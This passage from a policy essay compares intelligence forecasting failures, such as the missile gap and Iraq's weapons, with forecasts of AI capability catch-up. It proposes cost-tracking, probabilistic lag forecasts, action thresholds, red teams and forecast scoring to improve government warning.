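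Good organisation did not prevent the error. The agencies shared their evidence, the CIA consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959, and members of the board that approved the estimates could record dissents. The Air Force often dissented with higher numbers and the Army with lower ones. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but made different assumptions. Their estimates for these missiles were more accurate, though they did poorly on shorter-range ones.

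### Iraq in 2002

The second false alarm grew partly out of the failure to find Iraq's calutrons. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry, American agencies judged in November 1990 that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned how much they had missed, which influenced their estimates for years. In October 2002 they reported that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and probably held up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. After the invasion, investigators found no revived nuclear programme, no biological stockpile and no substantial chemical one.

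The Commission considers the agencies' starting hypothesis reasonable, given Iraq's record of using chemical weapons and deceiving inspectors. But the hypothesis "hardened into a presumption", and analysts began to require proof that Iraq had no weapons. Most agencies judged that the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for centrifuges. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts treated the rocket explanation as a cover story.

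Poor information sharing made matters worse. Nearly all the evidence for mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Some intelligence officers seriously doubted him, but their doubts never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who used the claims in a speech to the United Nations.

The Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the estimates. Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, largely agrees, because even the intelligence services of countries that opposed the war believed Iraq had active programmes. But he suspects analysts stopped examining the evidence carefully once they saw that war was coming. United Nations inspectors returned in late 2002 and found no banned weapons programmes, but the agencies did not reassess their estimates.

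An empty search should make analysts less confident that a weapons programme exists, by an amount that depends on how likely the search was to miss it. If an inspection would miss a real programme 80 per cent of the time, each one that finds nothing should multiply the odds that the programme exists by 0.8. Five independent inspections that find nothing would reduce even odds to 0.8^5, or about 0.33 to 1, which lowers the probability from 50 per cent to about 25. Analysts who attribute every empty search to good hiding multiply by 1 each time, so their estimate never changes. A multiplier close to 1 was defensible in the missile case, because American agencies could not search most of the Soviet Union. It was much harder to defend in Iraq, where inspectors were visiting suspected sites.

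### GPT-2 and the Chinese experiments

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it feared misuse of the full model and released only a version with 124 million parameters. Larger versions followed in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that this gave researchers time to study the risks before each larger release. When OpenAI published the full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no cases of either.

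Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had released its own language model in stages.

GPT-2 is less clearly a false alarm than the other two cases. OpenAI delayed the release as a precaution, made no dated prediction, and admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. The delay may have prevented some misuse, which could make the warning look like a false alarm, though OpenAI acknowledged that determined groups could build similar models without its help. It also expected misuse to become more likely as the output grew more reliable, so it may have been wrong mainly about the timing.

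Steinhardt's forecasters are a clearer example. They expected China to lead in the compute used for experiments by 2025, but DeepSeek caught up that January with far less compute than its American rivals had. Focusing on compute therefore led people to overestimate the chance that China would outspend its rivals and underestimate the chance that it would succeed cheaply.

### The same causes, opposite errors

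In both intelligence cases, analysts had strong fixed expectations and relied on the wrong indicators. They treated successful tests as evidence of deployed missiles, and a purchase of tubes as evidence of a centrifuge programme. Neither cause alone can explain why governments miss developments, but both help explain why an estimate, whether too high or too low, stays wrong once analysts have settled on it.

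Consensus is an even weaker explanation. Jervis suspects that successful estimates show as much agreement and mutual reinforcement as failures, because people often agree when they have good reasons to. Nobody has compared the two systematically.

In the intelligence cases, the previous surprise seems to have influenced the direction of the next error. Analysts overestimated Soviet missiles after Sputnik, and Iraq's weapons after the discoveries of 1991. Jervis calls this overlearning, meaning that people who have just been wrong take care not to repeat the mistake and are likely to make the opposite one. Ikani reports that the 2002 false alarm over Iraq was in turn one reason Paris and Berlin doubted American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022.

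AI forecasters have mostly behaved differently. They underestimated progress in 2022, and many did so again in 2025, after several years of evidence that they were too cautious. A steady trend may explain the difference, because a forecaster who corrects fully for last year's error can still be too low if the pace has increased since. Some claims do suggest overlearning, such as the claim that Kimi K3 had cut the American lead to weeks, when the model was far behind at hacking.

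### Were the errors reasonable?

A rival explanation is that nobody could have predicted the timing and analysts made sensible estimates that turned out to be wrong. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the missile estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". According to The American Interest (2007), Betts thinks the 2002 report on Iraq was the proper estimate to make from the available evidence.

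Jervis makes the fullest case for this view. The truth about Iraq was so strange that few would have believed it. Saddam Hussein kept up the appearance of having weapons partly to deter Iran. His scientists would not account for some missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and feared his anger. Jervis thinks considering other explanations would probably not have changed the estimate.

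But Jervis and the Commission both fault the agencies for being too certain. Jervis argues that the evidence was good enough to find against Saddam in a civil suit but not to convict him in a criminal trial. An estimate can thus reach a reasonable conclusion with too much confidence. This suggests a test for the seven cases. If the timing was unpredictable, a careful forecaster would have given a wide range, and the result should usually have fallen inside it.

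Unpredictability fits the efficiency estimates best, since researchers published very wide intervals and the evidence justified them. It also explains much of the surprise over Kimi K3, because Moonshot chose the release date and the reported forecasts were off by only months. It explains why few people picked DeepSeek as the company to watch, but not the surprise at DeepSeek's price, which was close to the trend. In 1961 nobody could have known that Iraq would later want calutrons, but governments did not need to foresee that to restrict the equipment.

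Bad luck doesn't explain why analysts misjudged the date of the Soviet bomb. The first explosion came before even the earliest date the CIA had given, and the calcium shipments had given analysts a reason to widen their range. Bad luck doesn't explain most of the tournament errors either. Minerva's appearance on the last day was unlucky for the forecasters, but luck should produce errors in both directions, and nearly all the large errors about AI capabilities were underestimates.

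Unpredictability is least help with the compute thresholds, because the Commission could have revised its figure without predicting any particular model.

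## What better warning would require

Most of the surprises about AI came from watching the wrong indicators or not revising expectations. No practice will prevent every such mistake, as Betts argued about intelligence failures in general, but governments could make them rarer and less harmful. The table lists six changes that would help.

| Change | Main cause it addresses | Best evidence for it |
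|---|---|---|
| Track the cost of reaching fixed abilities | Wrong indicator | Checks against past AI models |
| Publish the lag as a range of dates with probabilities | Fixed expectations | The misreading of the eight-month lag before Kimi K3 |
| Agree in advance who acts at what probability | Warning without response | Arithmetic and past cases |
| Have teams reproduce an ability with a rival's resources | Fixed expectations, especially mirror imaging | Two American nuclear projects |
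| Give analysts access to researchers and company data | Divided information | The DeepSeek case, which points both ways |
| Score every forecast | Fixed expectations and noise | Randomised trials and a study of Canadian intelligence |

### The cost of a fixed ability

Governments already count advanced chips and track the largest companies' spending. Both figures help predict what the leaders will do next, but neither would have shown how soon a company with DeepSeek's resources could match GPT-4.

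A government could choose a few AI abilities that worry it and define each by a test score. It would record when a model first reached that score and then, every few months, the least compute and money anyone had needed to reach it. The record would include distilled and open-weight models.

Past figures suggest this would have helped, since the published efficiency trend predicted roughly the amount of compute that DeepSeek used for V3. But a single unusual model can distort such estimates, as one did with some of MIRI's. Tracking several abilities, some with private tests, would make the estimates more reliable. Secrecy about compute is harder to overcome. A government would need either legal power to demand the figures or its own experiments.

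### Dates with probabilities attached

Before Kimi K3, people treated a measured lag of eight months as a forecast. A government could discourage this by publishing the chance that at least one follower will match a given ability by each of several dates.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that defenders need six months to protect hospitals, banks and utilities once a leading model can carry out a new kind of attack. The central estimate is that a model without safeguards will match the leading model after eight months, with a 30 per cent chance that this will take less than six. If the possible lags follow a lognormal distribution, which extends further towards long lags than short ones, these two estimates determine the rest of the distribution.

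| Months after the leader | Chance that a follower has matched it |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 6 | 30% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 12 | 77% |
| 16 | 90% |

The defenders have a 30 per cent chance of finishing too late, but someone who saw only the central estimate would think they had two months to spare. To reduce that risk to 10 per cent, they must finish within four months of the leader's release. They could do this by working faster, or by starting two months earlier if the leading company let them test its model before release.

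Forecasters should update the probabilities as time passes. If they put the chance of a follower at 10 per cent within four months and 30 per cent within six, and none has appeared after four, the chance that one will appear in the next two months is (30 − 10)/(100 − 10), or 22 per cent. A lag can be measured only after a follower has appeared, so it can't provide advance warning.

Lag figures are also open to political pressure. People who think export controls have failed will prefer a short lag, and those who want to show they work will prefer a long one. Either side can favor tests that support its view, since results vary with the tests used: DeepSeek's own implied a much shorter lag than CAISI's. The best protection is to settle the tests, the starting date and the definition of a match before anyone knows the results, as CAISI did with its benchmarks. Two offices in different departments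 could also publish separate estimates, which would show readers how much the figure depends on the method.

### Who acts, and at what probability

Officials also need to decide what probability would justify acting. Let C be the cost of preparing and L the loss that preparation would prevent. Preparing costs C whatever happens. Waiting costs L if the threat arrives and nothing if it doesn't, so with a probability p it costs p × L on average. Preparing is the cheaper choice when

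p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L

In the invented example, suppose extra staff and temporary protection would cost $10 million and prevent a $100 million loss if a follower caught up within six months. Preparing costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, so the defenders should act whenever the probability of the follower catching up in that time exceeds 10 per cent. At 30 per cent, waiting costs $30 million on average, three times as much as preparing, even though the follower will probably take longer than six months. If the protection would prevent only half the loss, the threshold rises to 20 per cent, so preparing is still worthwhile at 30 per cent.

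Different measures have different thresholds, and a plan can assign each to a particular official. The figures in this table are invented too.

| Measure | Cost as a share of the loss it prevents | Act above | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix known flaws in public systems | 2% | 2% | Head of the cybersecurity agency |
| Pay for extra staff and temporary protection | 10% | 10% | Minister for infrastructure |
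| Disconnect exposed systems from the internet | 40% | 40% | Head of government |

At a probability of 30 per cent, the agency and the minister would act and the head of government would wait.

Under such a plan, analysts estimate the probability, while officials who answer to voters decide in advance which losses are worth spending money to prevent. An official who does not want to spend the money may still press analysts to report 9 per cent instead of 11, but the plan would leave a record. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that reviews of past surprises focus on failures of warning, which lets policymakers avoid blame for not acting. They want reviews to examine why nobody heeded the warnings or made plans, and what the consequences were. A threshold agreed in advance would make those questions much easier to answer.

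The rule will produce many false alarms. When the probability is just over 10 per cent, about nine in ten preparations will prove unnecessary, and officials may stop listening to warnings, as Israel's stopped listening to Elazar after the false alarm of May 1973. Telling officials in advance how many false alarms to expect should help a little. Starting with measures that are useful anyway, such as fixing software flaws, should help more, because nobody will think them wasted if the attack never comes. Expensive measures will still use up goodwill, and officials should include that loss in C.

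### Teams that try to catch up

In 1941 the US Navy needed to know how quickly Japanese engineers could make torpedoes work in shallow water. The most direct way to answer such a question is to have engineers attempt the task with the resources a rival would have. An American laboratory did this for bomb design in the Nth Country Experiment, and Union Carbide did it for centrifuges.

Langan Riekhof and Lin propose adapting red teaming, a military exercise in which some participants play the enemy, to technology in general. Scientists and engineers would work within a rival's limits and build prototypes to find out how the rival might obtain an ability. For AI, a government could give a team about two thousand older chips, the published research and ordinary customer access to leading models. The team would try to match a score that a leading model had reached a year earlier, and the organisers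 would record the time, the chip-hours and the failed attempts. A government could afford several final training runs at the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3, although the experiments beforehand would add a lot to the cost.

If the team matches the score, a competent rival with the same resources probably can too. Failure would be weaker evidence, because the rival may still have better engineers or a different idea. Langan Riekhof and Lin warn that these exercises go wrong when participants know too little about the rival's thinking and culture, and so act as they themselves would. A team imitating DeepSeek would have needed someone who had studied its V2 paper.

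There is little evidence that such teams improve warning, and their results do not always make estimates more alarming. After Union Carbide's engineers got connected centrifuges working, the company raised most of its estimates of how long other countries would take, possibly because the engineers had seen how much a newcomer would have to learn.

A team that reproduces a dangerous ability also creates another copy that someone could steal. The government would have to guard the model and the method, and publish only how long the work took and how much it cost. Rivals could still infer from those figures that the task was feasible, as the Soviet Union learned from Hiroshima that a bomb would work. For the most dangerous abilities, the team could work on a harmless task of similar difficulty instead, though the result would be a less reliable guide to the time and cost of reproducing the dangerous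 one.

### Access to researchers and company data

According to The Cipher Brief, American intelligence analysts face heavy bureaucratic hurdles to contacting people in American industry because their agencies treat such contact as "foreign intelligence collection". The article argues that these rules made more sense when private companies had less to teach the agencies. It recommends regular, mostly unclassified exchanges with companies and universities, including those in allied countries.

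Contact alone is not enough, as OpenAI's briefing on its lead showed. Analysts would also need to consult people who disagree with one another and have data to check what they heard. The most useful data would be the compute and cost of each major training run and the date a model first reached a dangerous level of ability inside the company. That date may be months before the public release, and defenders could use the time to prepare.

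Companies will want to keep such figures confidential. An agency could agree to this and still use the figures in its published forecasts, which would partly solve the problem of the tournament entrant who knew GPT-4's results but could not use them. Chinese companies will not report to Washington, so U.S. analysts must rely on published papers, patents, commercial activity and tests of released models. Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend scanning these sources continuously, with help from AI tools. They say the hard part is deciding which developments will matter. A record of costs would help direct attention to companies that were close to an ability and could afford the remaining work.

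### What happens when people keep score

One forecast rarely shows how good a forecaster is, because events with a 10 per cent chance sometimes happen. Researchers average over many forecasts, usually with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores (1 − 0.9)^2 = 0.01 if it happens and 0.9^2 = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25.

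The largest experiments came from a tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies. Starting in 2011, five university groups competed to forecast political and economic events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the winning entry, the Good Judgment Project. The project began with 2,246 participants and covered 199 questions, which stayed open for 102 days on average.

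The researchers randomly assigned most participants to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training in probability. The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence. After the first year, the researchers put the best 60 forecasters, about 2 per cent of the total, into five teams of "superforecasters". The table gives second-year Brier scores for questions open at least a month. The project's version of the score runs from 0 to 2, so answering 50 per cent to a yes-or-no question earns 0.5.

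| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained individuals were in the last week, when much more was known. A warning service needs that kind of improvement. But the researchers chose the superforecasters for their results, so the comparison doesn't show how much of their accuracy came from talent and how much from working together. The researchers assigned training and ordinary teams at random, so the effects of those are more certain. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training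 improved scores by 6 to 11 per cent in each of four yearly tournaments.

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament despite their forecasting skill. The Good Judgment Project had tested forecasters on short-term political questions, for which forecasts of little change are usually right. Its training would need different examples for AI, including past trends in efficiency and test scores.

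### The Canadian record

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts. One exception is a Canadian government unit, where Alan Barnes, the head of the Middle East and Africa division, gave every term for likelihood a numerical value. "Very unlikely" meant 10 per cent and "almost certain" meant 90. Analysts recorded the numbers internally but left them out of their reports, as the psychologist David Mandel explains in Policy Options. An agency can therefore track its accuracy without publishing anything secret.

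Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of these forecasts, which fifteen analysts made between 2005 and 2011. Excluding the few that gave exactly even odds, 94 per cent were on the right side of 50 per cent. The average Brier score was 0.074 on the scale where constant even odds earn 0.25. The analysts' main fault was too little confidence, especially on difficult and important questions. Mandel and Barnes corrected this by making each probability f more extreme:

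t = f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

The correction worked best when *a* was 2.2, which turns a forecast of 75 per cent into one of 92 per cent. It reduced the typical gap between the stated probability and how often the events happened from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. The correction was tested on the same forecasts used to fit it, so it would probably do less well on new ones.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, doubt that the record shows exceptional skill. Almost all the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and more than half were almost perfect, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. Experts rated the difficulty only after they knew the outcomes. Tetlock and Mellers also note that the Brier score treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, although missing a major event is usually worse. A warning service should therefore also add up the losses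 from its misses and false alarms, using the figures the cost and loss rule already supplies.

About a fifth of the Canadian forecasts with numbers were too vague for anyone to tell clearly whether they had come true. Predictions that a rival will "catch up" in AI are also too vague unless the forecaster names a test and a date.

### Officials need different corrections

The military and civilian officials who receive warnings appear to have the opposite bias, overconfidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty countries who were studying at military colleges in the United States, Canada and Norway and at the NATO Defense College in Italy. They estimated the chance that statements about world affairs were true. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance were true 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent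 chance were true 32 per cent of the time. Of the officials who gave numerical answers, 68 per cent would have scored better by answering 50 per cent to everything.

Friedman randomly chose some participants to spend about two minutes reading a short explanation of these errors before they answered. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. That is a large improvement for two minutes of reading, but the trained group still did worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always giving even odds. Friedman's surveys also measured quick personal judgments, while the Canadian forecasts had passed through managers and colleagues.

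The Canadian correction would have made most of Friedman's officials less accurate, because their estimates needed to move towards 50 per cent. An agency must therefore score its own people's estimates before it can correct them. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) worry in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that general warnings about overconfidence make analysts too timid.

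Mandel and Tetlock answer the objection that such research costs too much by comparing its cost with that of a single disastrous decision. IARPA's tournament cost about $5 million a year, according to Tetlock and Mellers. A year of it would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a trillion-dollar mistake by 1 in 200,000. This is a convincing argument for scoring forecasts, but almost any research would pass the same test, so it does not help an agency choose between methods.

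### The techniques that agencies already use

American agencies have relied more on structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to counter bias. A 2004 law, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimates on Iraq, required their use. Yet *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) found that the techniques had still received little systematic evaluation.

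Heuer invented one of the best-known structured analytic techniques, the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists possible explanations across the top of a table and evidence down the side, marks how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, and chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it. Having to consider alternatives ought to help analysts with fixed expectations. But the method gives no weight to evidence in favour of an explanation, and Mandel and Tetlock point out that analysts can interpret "consistent" in several ways, which makes their results vary more.

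In one trial, researchers randomly assigned fifty British analysts to use a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses or to reason as they liked. The analysts had to work out which of four tribes a person belonged to from statistics about each tribe. Those who used the technique were slightly less accurate. Mandel and Tetlock report that they were also more prone to giving separate possibilities probabilities that added up to more than the probability they gave the whole group. An analyst tracking AI would make this mistake by giving six companies separate chances of being the first to catch up that added up to more than the chance that any of them would. Across six experiments, the technique has had little or no overall benefit. Heuer, who developed it, doubted that experiments could settle the matter and preferred to "stick with my common sense judgment".

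Simple arithmetic worked better in the British trial. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then averaging across analysts, reduced the average error by 61 per cent. Averaging works because people's mistakes partly cancel out, so it would have helped much less in the AI tournaments, where nearly all the large errors were in the same direction. Those forecasters needed better information about trends, or a result from a team that had tried the task.

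### Proposals for new institutions

The Cipher Brief proposes turning a small office under the US Director of National Intelligence into a Techno-Economic Intelligence Center. It would write analysis from secret and public sources, plan what the agencies should collect and deal with companies. Separately, the National Intelligence Council would assess important technologies and brief Congress and the public each year. The centre would help bring together divided information, but its analysts could still share a mistaken expectation, as the analysts of the Soviet bomb did. A yearly assessment would also be too slow for AI, since Moonshot released K3.1 Pro just over three months after K3.

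Langan Riekhof and Lin focus on the people who receive warnings. They propose a permanent devil's advocate among decision makers to make them consider and prepare for unlikely events. They also want governments to write and rehearse response plans, and to decide beforehand who will speak to the public in a crisis. Devil's advocacy has more experimental support than the analysis of competing hypotheses. But leaders can learn to ignore someone whose job is to object, and an advocate would be harder to dismiss when pointing to a threshold the leaders had set themselves. The response plans are essential to the cost and loss rule, because nobody can estimate the cost of a measure that hasn't been designed.

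Proposals in the US Congress in late 2026 would set up federal evaluations of advanced models, and one draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). These evaluators could record when a leading model first reached a dangerous ability, perhaps months before its release, which would give defenders an earlier start. But they could not inspect Chinese companies, so they would still have to forecast when those companies would reach the same ability.

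Some people would rather spend money on resilience than on better warning. Langan Riekhof and Lin, who recommend both, quote Warren Buffett's remark that predicting rain doesn't count but building arks does. This is right for cheap precautions. If fixing a flaw costs 2 per cent of the loss it prevents, a government should fix it without waiting for a better forecast. But a government cannot afford every expensive precaution at once, and it needs forecasts to choose among them. For example, whether to disconnect hospitals from the internet may depend on whether the chance of an attack is 30 per cent or 50.
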